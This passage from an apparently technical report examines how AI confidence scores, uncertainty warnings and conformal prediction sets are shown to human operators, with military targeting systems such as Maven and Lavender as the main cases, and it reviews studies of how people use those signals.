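Even the original users may come to respond differently to the scores, although Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people's habits stay fixed. In the dot experiment in the previous section, participants learned within 50 trials to discount an overconfident AI when they saw the right answers. Experienced operators might also learn to discount exaggerated scores, while newcomers would still take them at face value, so the same display would affect the two groups differently.

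These objections apply less to aligned scores, which still match observed frequencies, both overall and at each level of the operator's confidence, if the developer aligns them through multicalibration. However, operators have to state their own confidence before seeing the score, which takes time. Four confidence levels with ten score bins each would also require about 4,000 checked cases, at 100 per bin.

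For most displays, it is better to show the calibrated score and address people's habits openly, through training and written thresholds. Understated scores could still be useful in a training simulator. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recommends that the model's calibrated probability remain available and that any altered version be clearly labeled, with its purpose stated.

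## What is known about scores shown to military operators?

Almost all participants in these experiments were civilians, and none had to decide whether to open fire. Much less is known about military operators. Some systems show them machine-made labels or ratings, but public accounts rarely explain what the numbers mean, and no calibration results for these systems appear to have been published.

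### Aided target recognition

The lack of a usable score was already a complaint in 2003, when *An informative confidence metric for ATR* argued that image analysts need a reliability estimate with every target that software finds in a radar image. The paper, which Sandia National Laboratories lists among its publications, said this need had "generally been overlooked or ignored".

In 2020, the US Army let soldiers and reporters try ATLAS, a prototype that searches infrared video for people and vehicles. Breaking Defense (2020) describes its touchscreen but mentions no confidence score. The screen showed close-up pictures of possible targets along its left edge. When the user tapped one, a turret swung its cannon towards the target and the software chose the ammunition. By then, 44 soldiers had tried ATLAS without firing live ammunition, and the Army was collecting their opinions of the interface.

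Confidence scores can affect what operators see even when the screen does not display them. If ATLAS discarded detections that scored below a threshold, as object detectors normally do, its scores determined which pictures the soldiers saw. A soldier who sees only the picture cannot tell whether the detection scored just above the threshold or far above it.

### Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines images and other intelligence on one map. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September.

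*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes what military operators see in Maven. Computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone video and mark them with yellow boxes, and analysts review the labels. A user can then select a target, compare available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the strike. The explainer doesn't mention confidence scores or calibration results, but Maven may have both, since much about it is secret.

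The public performance figures measure accuracy or speed. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that an early algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after its combat trials began. This figure is an average over all outputs, so it does not show whether labels with high scores were right more often than those with lower scores.

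The 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven through a series of exercises. In interviews for *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), its soldiers recalled that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and that they worked with the developers to improve it. Probasco also reports that Maven can store assessments of strike damage. If each record included the model's original score and the sensing conditions, the military could use these records to measure calibration in the field, though only for targets it had struck. It is unclear whether anyone does this.

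Officials praise Maven mainly for its speed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. He also said AI helps leaders make better decisions faster. The number of strikes supports the claim about speed but does not show how many targets Maven or its users identified correctly.

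Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for Defense Department officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. According to its headline, harm increased after the US introduced AI. That alone does not show that AI caused the increase, and the number of strikes Maven supported is still classified.

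Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and seriously injured a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Shabibi mentions no confidence score, so this case is not evidence that anyone misread one. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but even a perfectly calibrated score of 99% for "vehicle" would not have indicated who was inside.

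### Lavender

Lavender, an Israeli system, rates people instead of labelling images. Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, a +972 Magazine report, and wrote that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. According to the report, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, a person with several incriminating features would reach a high rating and so automatically become a potential target. One officer told Abraham of spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

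In a passage of the report reproduced on iSideWith, a discussion site, the officers said that intelligence staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and judged that it was right in about 90% of cases. The army then approved Lavender for wide use, about two weeks into the war.

Random sampling was the right method, and with 300 people the margin of error would be about 3 points. But the result is the average accuracy for everyone above a cutoff, so it doesn't show whether the ratings were calibrated. If Lavender was right more often about people with the highest ratings, an officer who applied the 90% average to everyone would be too confident about those just above the cutoff. The figure would also stop applying if the army lowered the cutoff, because that would add people with weaker evidence against them.

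It is also unclear what counted as a correct result. The passage on iSideWith refers to affiliation with Hamas, while Common Dreams quotes a commentator who took the other 10% to be people outside Hamas's military wing. Marking a civil servant in the Hamas government would be correct by the first standard but an error by the second. Either way, the check compared Lavender's results with the judgement of intelligence staff, who could also be wrong. If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of them.

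The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said that information systems are "merely tools for analysts", who have orders to verify independently that each target is acceptable under international law and the military's own restrictions. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, criticises the military's use of AI but concedes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. The dispute is mainly about how carefully people checked the results. Neither the report nor the denial gives the accuracy at each rating, which a test of calibration would require.

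### Army experiments with soldiers and commanders' displays

*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) tested how soldiers use a probability when they have to decide quickly. The analysis covered 29 of the 36 active-duty soldiers recruited. In virtual reality, a figure in uniform walked towards the participant along a street, starting 50 or 75 metres away. The participant had to decide from the camouflage whether the figure was a friend or an enemy, while watching nearby windows for a civilian.

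A box surrounded the figure in all three conditions. In one, the soldiers saw only the box. In the other two, they also saw an estimate of the threat, from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy", shown either as a partly filled bar or as a row of ten dots, where eight filled dots meant roughly 80% enemy. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

The researchers expected the estimates to reduce errors, but found little evidence that they did overall. Soldiers misjudged 40% of the figures that started far away and 30% of those that started nearer. The display did seem to change which mistakes they made. The table shows how often their answers were wrong when the camouflage was purely friendly or purely enemy.

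| Starting distance and display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near, box only | 10% | 34% |
| Near, box and dots | 5% | 28% |
| Far, box only | 18% | 38% |
| Far, box and dots | 33% | 37% |

When soldiers saw only the box, they were more careful about answering "enemy" than "friendly". Gardony and colleagues attribute this to the soldiers' training to avoid friendly fire. For distant figures, the difference disappeared when the soldiers saw the dots or the bar. The researchers conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when the target was hard to see.

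This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the pattern of errors and did not report how often soldiers followed the estimate. They also did not report how often an estimate of, say, 80% was right, so readers cannot tell whether relying on it was reasonable. If the table is accurate, the dots raised the share of distant "enemy" answers that were really friendly soldiers from about a fifth to a third. But the 95% intervals for those shares, 6% to 34% and 20% to 47%, overlap considerably. A programming error also delayed responses to distant figures by about a second, so the researchers could not compare response times.

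*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) tested two versions of a commander's map on which aided target recognition had identified the targets. One printed the probability beside each target, and the other showed a dot that revealed the probability when the user pointed at it. The simulation paused at decision points to test how well users understood the situation, and they did best with the printed probabilities. The sample was small and the study compared only these two designs. The result supports printing the probability beside the target, but the published summary gives no evidence that the probabilities were accurate.

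### Do the civilian findings apply to soldiers?

Some findings from studies of civilians should also apply to soldiers because they depend on arithmetic. For example, soldiers need many confirmed outcomes to notice that a score is wrong, whatever their training. Other findings depend on the person and the job, so they may not apply to soldiers. Even the Army Research Laboratory's study of AI probabilities tested civilians.

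Training could help, depending on what it covers. The Army is preparing an eight-hour course for Maven operators, according to the Army article *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. In the photograph experiment, telling people that an AI was overconfident hardly improved their decisions, but people in the dot experiment learned to correct the scores by seeing the right answers. Practice cases with immediate answers would therefore probably help operators more than a lesson on what confidence means.

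Time pressure will probably be much greater than in most of the civilian studies. Probasco reports that Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 decisions an hour on which targets to choose or dismiss. A team of 20, the size of the targeting cell in the exercises, would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, even if all 20 did nothing else. In the virtual-reality study, soldiers took an average of 3.3 seconds. People in a hurry might follow a score without thinking or ignore it, and the civilian results do not show which is more likely.

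A chain of command creates problems that people deciding alone do not have. In Maven, a request to strike passes up the chain. An analyst may see "tank, 70%" in a hazy image, while the commander who approves the strike receives only the word "tank". A calibrated score can help the commander only if it is passed on with the label. A junior analyst may also hesitate to question a target that a superior has already accepted.

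Rare targets and scarce feedback probably make matters worse, because operators see fewer mistakes than most of the civilian participants did, and the system may have changed by the time anyone confirms those mistakes. In the Army Research Laboratory position paper *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, Marusich, Files and colleagues cite evidence that people's trust can lag well behind changes in a system's reliability. They also note that most such studies used systems with constant reliability, whereas the reliability of a crew's system changes when fog arrives.

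### Research on better uncertainty estimates

Tomsett and colleagues argued in 2020 that coalition operations leave people too little time to learn a system's weaknesses from experience. Tomsett and colleagues give four reasons:

- Units cannot label enough new data to retrain the models.
- Conditions change during an operation.
- Opponents try to deceive the software.
- Analysts may have to use a partner's unfamiliar tools, depending on where they are and which network connections work.

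They conclude that the system should tell the user, case by case, how uncertain it is. But the same four problems also make the uncertainty estimate less reliable. Marusich, Files and colleagues support this line of research but acknowledge that there are still many gaps in measuring uncertainty reliably.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has funded work on this problem through its Enabling Confidence programme. In *Enabling Confidence in AI*, programme manager Jacobs calls the "probabilities" from conventional machine learning "notional" because nothing ties them to the true distribution of outcomes. In Jacobs's example, one model estimates a target's distance and speed from radar data, a second estimates how uncertain those figures are, and a tracking program uses both estimates.

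The uncertainty estimate therefore goes first to another program. Suppose one sensor places a vehicle 10.0 kilometres away with a typical error of 100 metres, and another places it at 10.4 kilometres with a typical error of 300 metres. If the errors are independent, the usual method weights each reading by one divided by its squared error, which gives 10.04 kilometres. But if the first sensor's typical error is really 400 metres, the best estimate is 10.26 kilometres. An overconfident sensor can shift the displayed position by about 220 metres, and an operator who sees only the combined result cannot detect the shift. Jacobs suggests that better estimates could let people supervise defensive systems at a higher level, but gives no performance figures.

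Specialists disagree about how much of this uncertainty to show people. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) summarises a workshop held for the US Army in September 2022. Aaron Luttman of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory said that a full range of probabilities seldom matters in practice but could help operators explain their actions. Catherine Crawford of IBM thought that some decision-makers might find such ranges unhelpful or even unsettling. Karen Feigh of Georgia Tech described a study in which people who saw more of the information behind an AI's suggestions trusted the AI less but were better at recognising its mistakes. A display that lowers trust may therefore still be an improvement.

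### Testing requirements

It is unclear whether any US or NATO testing rule requires calibrated scores. The closest public example is a pilot programme to accredit computer-vision models, run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced such models for Maven. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reports that the agency wanted to set a government standard for assessing how robust and reliable such models are. Accreditation evaluates the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures (NGA, 2024). By 2026, the agency was inviting companies to a 90-day accreditation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*.

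An assessment of methodology and robustness could include calibration, but it doesn't have to. A model can stay accurate in haze and still have confidence scores that are 20 points too high. At the 2022 workshop, Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology said there was no standard method for assessing trustworthiness across AI products. Frase recommended stricter testing for riskier products, as US regulators require for medical devices, and a shared store of test results and field data.

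A useful calibration rule would have to set the largest permitted gap between confidence and accuracy, and how many cases must be checked in each sensing condition. Until such a rule is public, a buyer should ask for the test results, because an accreditation certificate alone does not show that the scores are calibrated.

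## Should the display separate poor data from unfamiliar situations?

Operators can't tell from a confidence score why it is low, even if the score is well tested and calibrated. A drone crew might see "tank, 50%" for two vehicles. One is a type well represented in the training data, but the image is blurred. The other appears in a sharp image, but the training data contained nothing like it.

The blurred image causes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data and would remain after more training. The unknown type causes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and would shrink with suitable training images. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) links the growing interest in this distinction to practical uses of machine learning and their safety requirements.

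The crew should respond differently to the two vehicles. It should get a better look at the blurred one, for instance by flying closer. An analyst may see no more in the blurred image than the crew did. For the unknown type, the crew should send the image to an analyst or check another source, such as a patrol. Flying closer would only give the model a sharper image of a vehicle it cannot identify, and might even raise the score.

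### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

The usual way to tell the two cases apart is to compare the members of an ensemble. The calculation uses entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

With two classes, entropy is 0 bits when one class is certain and 1 bit when both are equally likely. For M members with probabilities p₁ to p_M and average p̄, the total splits into two parts:

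$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}D(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the members' average entropy. The epistemic part is their disagreement, and D measures how far each member's probabilities are from the average. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls this arguably the most common entropy-based approach. The table applies it to four networks choosing between "tank" and "truck".

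| Members' probabilities for "tank" | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The top two rows would look the same on a display that shows only the average. In the top row, all four networks are uncertain, which is appropriate if the image is blurred. In the middle row, each network is nearly certain but they contradict each other, which can happen when nothing in their training settles the question. The bottom row shows that the method can miss an error when the networks agree. If all four mistake an unknown vehicle for a tank, the operator gets no warning from either number.

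The split requires several predictions for each image. *Measuring Classification Decision Certainty and Doubt* (Berenbeim, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023), a proposal from the US Army Cyber Institute, instead uses one set of probabilities. It defines "certainty" as the gap between the top class and each rival, and "doubt" as one divided by that gap. With the ensemble's average as input, the top two rows both have zero certainty and infinite doubt, so these scores cannot separate poor data from an unfamiliar vehicle.

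### Evidence and distance

An evidential network produces an epistemic signal without an ensemble. Tomsett and colleagues explain that it gives each class an amount of evidence instead of a single probability. If the amounts are 50 for "tank" and 50 for "truck", the probability of a tank is 50%, and values between about 40% and 60% are plausible. If the amounts are 1 and 1, the probability is still 50%, but every value from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. A low total amount of evidence therefore indicates an unfamiliar input.

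*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet. Two evidential networks separated right labels from wrong ones clearly better than the other methods, but they were less accurate. When the researchers required similar accuracy from all methods, the advantage disappeared.

Another approach measures distance from the training data. Just before its final layer, a network represents each image as a list of numbers, called features. The software stores the average features of every known class and measures how far a new image's features are from the nearest average. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, also accounts for how widely each class's features vary. A large distance triggers a warning even if the softmax score is 99%.

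### Unknown vehicles in radar images

How well a distance warning works depends heavily on which vehicles are unknown. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (Lee and Kim, 2024) trained networks on some of the ten MSTAR vehicle types and tested them on all ten. The table gives the AUROC for separating known from unknown vehicles, using a quarter of the training images. The last column is for the paper's own version, which compares a new image's features with those of individual training images.

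| Types left out of training | Mahalanobis distance | Lee and Kim's version |
|---|---|---|
| D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| BMP-2, BTR-70, D7, ZIL-131, ZSU-23 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BTR-70 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| All except 2S1, BMP-2 and BRDM-2 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

At 0.45, unknown vehicles looked slightly more familiar than known ones. The softmax score also separated known from unknown vehicles fairly well for the split in the top row but much less well when the known and unknown types were swapped. A supplier who tests only one split could therefore report an excellent result for a warning that fails on other vehicles.

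A good AUROC does not guarantee a useful warning, because the warning also depends on the distance chosen to trigger it. Lee and Kim set that threshold at the largest distance in the training data for each class. For the split in the top row, with all the training images, the AUROC was 0.93, but the warning caught only 9% of the unknown vehicles. With a tenth of the images, the same rule flagged every unknown vehicle but also 98% of the known ones.

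Training a network to reject some known vehicles can help it reject unfamiliar ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR*, used six MSTAR vehicle types as known and four as unknown. In each training round, they treated two of the six known types as unknown and trained the network to reject them. In the standard test, the best version accepted only 0.4% of the unknown vehicles as known. When the radar's depression angle changed, it accepted 8%, although its recognition of known vehicles hardly changed, at 97%.

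All these results may overstate performance in the field, because a detector could succeed partly by relying on MSTAR's distinctive backgrounds instead of the vehicles.

### Do the two numbers measure different things?

Showing separate numbers for poor data (aleatoric uncertainty) and unfamiliar situations (epistemic uncertainty) helps only if the numbers can vary separately, and in practice they mostly rise and fall together. Mucsányi and colleagues used entropy to split uncertainty into these two parts for twelve methods, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential networks. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99. An operator might therefore read two high numbers as two separate reasons to worry when they measure almost the same thing.

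Some correlation is expected because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous training images, so models also know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty of an ordinary network. This suggests that the two kinds of uncertainty can be partly separated by using two different tools, rather than by splitting one ensemble's entropy.

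The distance method has limits on photographs too. The unfamiliar images in this test were artificially corrupted photographs. The method was the best at detecting them, but the researchers had tuned it on the same level of corruption, and it lost its lead one level higher. Many of the corruptions were kinds of blur and noise, which a drone crew would call poor data. The tests also covered only two image collections and fully trained networks, and the split may behave differently in models with little training data.

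Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) object to the formula itself in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Suppose a model has no information about whether a vehicle is a tank or a truck, so every probability of "tank" from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. Nearly all its uncertainty should be epistemic, but the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 of epistemic. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit when only two equally plausible probabilities remain, 0 and 100%, even though the model then has enough information to rule out everything in between. They conclude that the formula measures conflict rather than ignorance.

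Those who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement reply that all the uncertainty should count as epistemic when the only predictions still possible are "certainly a tank" and "certainly a truck". Finding out which is right would remove all of it. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* treats both definitions as equally well founded. The practical problem for operators is that a model with very little knowledge can produce a reading that mostly suggests poor data.

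In Wimmer and colleagues' experiments with deep ensembles, separating the two kinds of uncertainty identified poor data better than it identified unfamiliar shapes or a lack of training. When they shrank small photographs and handwritten digits to 3 by 3 pixels, the aleatoric estimate rose, as it should. But when they trained an ensemble on rectangles and showed it irregular polygons, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates both rose. On small photographs, the aleatoric estimate also fell as they added training images, although by definition more training should not reduce it.

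Another objection is that the distinction depends on what someone counts as learnable. Blur is irreducible if the crew has only this image, but not if the drone can fly closer. ICLR Blogposts describes the same problem for chatbots, which can ask a follow-up question, and for models that are too simple for their task, which need a better design rather than more data. The article cites two engineers, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that the labels only express which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. Even Tomsett and colleagues, who support the distinction, give a noisy image as an example of epistemic uncertainty, because it looks different from the training images. By that standard, the blurred vehicle could belong in either category.

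Critics still see some uses for the two numbers. *Position* (2025), which argues against the distinction for chatbots and similar systems, concedes that separate numbers have been useful in structured tasks such as classification, which includes naming vehicles. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) warns that disagreement can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove, but finds it useful for choosing new training images. A developer could therefore use disagreement to decide which of a thousand recorded vehicles analysts should label. A poor estimate would then waste some of the analysts' time, whereas on a crew's display it could lead to a wrong decision about a vehicle.

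### What people do with two signals

Few experiments have shown people two kinds of uncertainty separately. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) reports the closest ones, three experiments in which 923 members of the public played electricity grid operators in an area with a high fire risk. Each chart showed a wind forecast with a band for its spread, and some also showed whether forecasters had low or high confidence in it. Participants decided whether to shut off the power before the wind passed 50 miles per hour.

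The confidence label changed people's decisions. Later experiments tested icons below the chart as well as colour, transparency and blur on the band itself, and several of these designs had similar effects to text. A familiarity warning might therefore work without words, which would save space on a crowded screen.

But the experiments don't show that a second signal improves decisions. With the payments the researchers used, the best choice was to shut off the power whenever the chance of dangerous wind was above 35%. The confidence label didn't affect that choice because they set the outcomes to match the charts. The label also expressed people's judgement of a forecast, not a model's estimate of uncertainty due to limited knowledge.

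*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) asked about the distinction more directly, in a survey of 136 US clinicians about software that prescribes drugs and refers uncertain cases to a person. The clinicians chose what the software should show them when the medical evidence supported several treatments and when the software had seen too few similar patients.

| Preferred display | Several reasonable treatments | Too few similar patients |
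|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence scores | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's data without a recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

About 60% of the clinicians surveyed said the two cases required fundamentally different approaches, while 23% would have handled both the same way. This supports treating unfamiliar cases differently, but more than a third still wanted to see the options when the software had little relevant experience. The survey measured clinicians' preferences, not the quality of their decisions, and most of them worked in one hospital system. The survey also specified which kind of uncertainty was present, which real software would have to detect.

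### One score with a warning

The evidence does not support showing operators separate uncertainty numbers for poor data and unfamiliar situations. The usual formula does not separate the two well, and no experiment described here found that people decide better with both numbers. The best-supported design is a single calibrated score with a warning for unfamiliar inputs. ICLR Blogposts describes methods of this kind, which check how far an input is from the training data, then check the ordinary score, and withhold the prediction if either check fails.

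A familiarity warning also gives operators information they lack. They can usually see that a photograph is blurred, but they cannot see which vehicles were in the training data. In Tomsett and colleagues' camouflage example, high epistemic uncertainty alerts the analyst not to trust the label. When the warning is on, the display should hide the score, as it should in untested conditions.

Most warnings may still be false if unfamiliar vehicles are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 vehicles are unfamiliar, and the warning catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the familiar ones. It flags 18 unfamiliar vehicles and 49 familiar ones, so about one warning in four is correct. That may be acceptable if a false warning requires only a second look, but the crew needs time to check all 67 flagged vehicles. The other two unfamiliar vehicles get ordinary scores, so operators should not treat the absence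 of a warning as proof that a vehicle is familiar.

Before adding a warning, a developer should train the model several times, leaving out a different vehicle type each time, repeat the test at new angles and in bad weather, and report the worst result as well as the average. With an AUROC near 0.5, as in two of Lee and Kim's five splits, the warning would come on almost at random, so the display would be better without it.

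## Would a set of possible answers serve operators better than one number?

The software could list every plausible label, such as "tank or self-propelled gun", instead of showing one label with a score, such as "tank, 55%". Such a list is called a prediction set, and conformal prediction is a procedure for building sets that contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It achieves that rate even if the model's scores are badly calibrated, though a model that ranks labels poorly will need larger sets.

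### Building a set

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and a held-out set of labelled cases. Suppose a developer has 99 held-out images and wants sets that contain the correct label 90% of the time.

1. For each image, the developer looks up the share that the model gave to the true label and subtracts it from 1. If a tank got 92% for "tank", its misfit score is 0.08. If it got only 5%, the misfit score is 0.95.
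2. The developer sorts the 99 misfit scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.80.
3. For a new image, the software lists every label whose misfit score is 0.80 or less, which means every label with a share of at least 20%.

| Tank | Self-propelled gun | Truck | Car | Set shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5% | 2% | 1% | Tank |
| 55% | 35% | 7% | 3% | Tank or self-propelled gun |
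| 30% | 26% | 23% | 21% | All four |

In general, with n held-out cases and a permitted miss rate α, the cutoff q̂ is the k-th smallest misfit score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The set for an image x is

$$C(x)=\{\,y : 1-\hat p_y(x)\le \hat q\,\}$$

The 90th score is the right cutoff because the new image counts as the hundredth case. If nothing distinguishes it from the other 99, its misfit score for the true label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. That score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes the true label. By the same arithmetic, a 99% target needs at least 99 cases. With fewer, the software would have to list every label every time to meet the target.

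A set can also be empty. If the cutoff were 0.40, the software would list only labels with a share of at least 60%, so an image split evenly between two labels would get none. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) explain in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* that an empty set usually indicates a very ambiguous image with this simple misfit score, but extreme confidence with some other scoring rules. An operator could not guess which, so the display should explain any empty set it shows.

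### What the guarantee covers

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, state the guarantee as

$$\mathbb{P}\{Y_{n+1}\in C_n(X_{n+1})\}\ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds for any model and any number of held-out cases, as long as the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable. This means that every order of the cases is equally probable, so nobody could pick out the new case by its properties. Independent draws from the same population are exchangeable, but a new vehicle and 99 video frames of ten other vehicles are not, because the frames resemble each other more than they resemble the new vehicle.

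The 90% is an average over new cases and over possible choices of the held-out cases, so the long-run rate for any one choice may be higher or lower. With 99 independent held-out cases, that rate will usually be between 83% and 95%, and with 1,000 it will usually be between 88% and 92%.

As with scores, the average can hide large differences between conditions. Sets that contain the truth 90% of the time overall could still miss it more than half the time at night. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe this average guarantee as "personalized". Tibshirani and colleagues show that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee the rate for each individual input unless its sets are too large to be useful.

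How often a set contains the true label may also depend on the size of the set. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 sets contain all four possible labels, and so always include the true one, while the other 700 contain a single label. The overall rate can reach 90% even if only 600 of those 700 are correct, or 86%. An operator who sees only "tank" and assumes a 90% chance that it is correct would then be overconfident. A good scoring rule can reduce this problem, but a tester has to check the rate separately for each set size.

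### Coverage when conditions change

Fog breaks exchangeability because foggy images are recognisably different from the clear held-out ones. If the true label's share falls below 20% in three out of ten foggy images, the sets contain the true label only 70% of the time. Longer sets can partly offset this. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) applied severe blur, snow and frost to photographs in 1,000 classes. For harder images, the median set grew from 15 labels to between 41 and 63, and the sets contained the true label about 80% of the time, against a target of 95%. Sets lengthen only if the model becomes less confident, so a model that remains confident in the dark, like the two small vision-language models described earlier, would produce short sets that are mostly wrong.

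To get coverage by group, a developer fits a separate cutoff for each condition, using held-out cases from that condition. Five conditions with 99 cases each require 495 in all. The coverage guarantee then holds on average within each condition, but overlapping groups require more complicated methods and more data.

The groups can also be classes, which matters for rare targets. If 50 of 1,000 vehicles are tanks, the sets can contain the true label for 90% of all vehicles but for only ten of the tanks. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulated an expert who always picks the true label if it is in the set. This expert would identify only those ten tanks. In the simulations, a scoring rule that favours rare classes raised accuracy on the worst-served classes and lowered it only slightly on the best-served ones.

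**Reweighting** is suited to cases where how often each condition occurs has changed. If 20 of 100 held-out images are foggy but half of the images in the field are foggy, each foggy held-out image should count four times as much as a clear one when the developer sets the cutoff. The developer has to know the new frequency, and foggy images in the field must resemble those in the test. Reweighting cannot help with a condition that is missing from the held-out images.

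**Adaptive thresholds** move as outcomes arrive. Hullman and colleagues cite Gibbs and Candès (2021) and several later papers for this approach. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, use an update that, for a single cutoff, has the form

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(\text{miss}_t-\alpha)$$

where miss is 1 if the set left out the truth and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and a step size η of 0.01, each miss raises the cutoff by 0.009, which lengthens later sets, and each success lowers it by 0.001. The two balance when one set in ten misses. This works without exchangeability, because the cutoff cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. The miss rate over T cases therefore differs from 10% by at most about 1/(ηT).

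That limit is 10 points after 1,000 confirmed cases and 1 point after 10,000, so a unit that confirms a few vehicles a week would wait years for a useful guarantee. Larger steps shorten the wait but make the sets change length abruptly. The method also controls only the long-run average, so its sets could still be too long by day and too short at night.

### Trials with people

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal sets with sets of fixed length. Each of 450 people did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. In each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw conformal sets. Those who saw sets were also told how often the sets contained the right answer, and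 everyone saw the right answer after each case.

| Task | Average length of conformal sets | Truth in conformal set | Truth in three-label set | Gain in accuracy over three-label sets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.7 | 94% | 95% | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.5 | 92% | 94% | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.8 | 98% | 98% | 0.7 |

People were more accurate with conformal sets in all three tasks, and the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. On emotions, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who saw a fixed set of three labels. Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label, while the fixed sets always included at least two wrong ones. The trial therefore shows that a list should be short when the model's confidence is high, but not that a list is better than a score, because no participant saw a score. The model alone was more accurate than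 people with conformal sets on two of the tasks, including emotions, where it was right 67.2% of the time.

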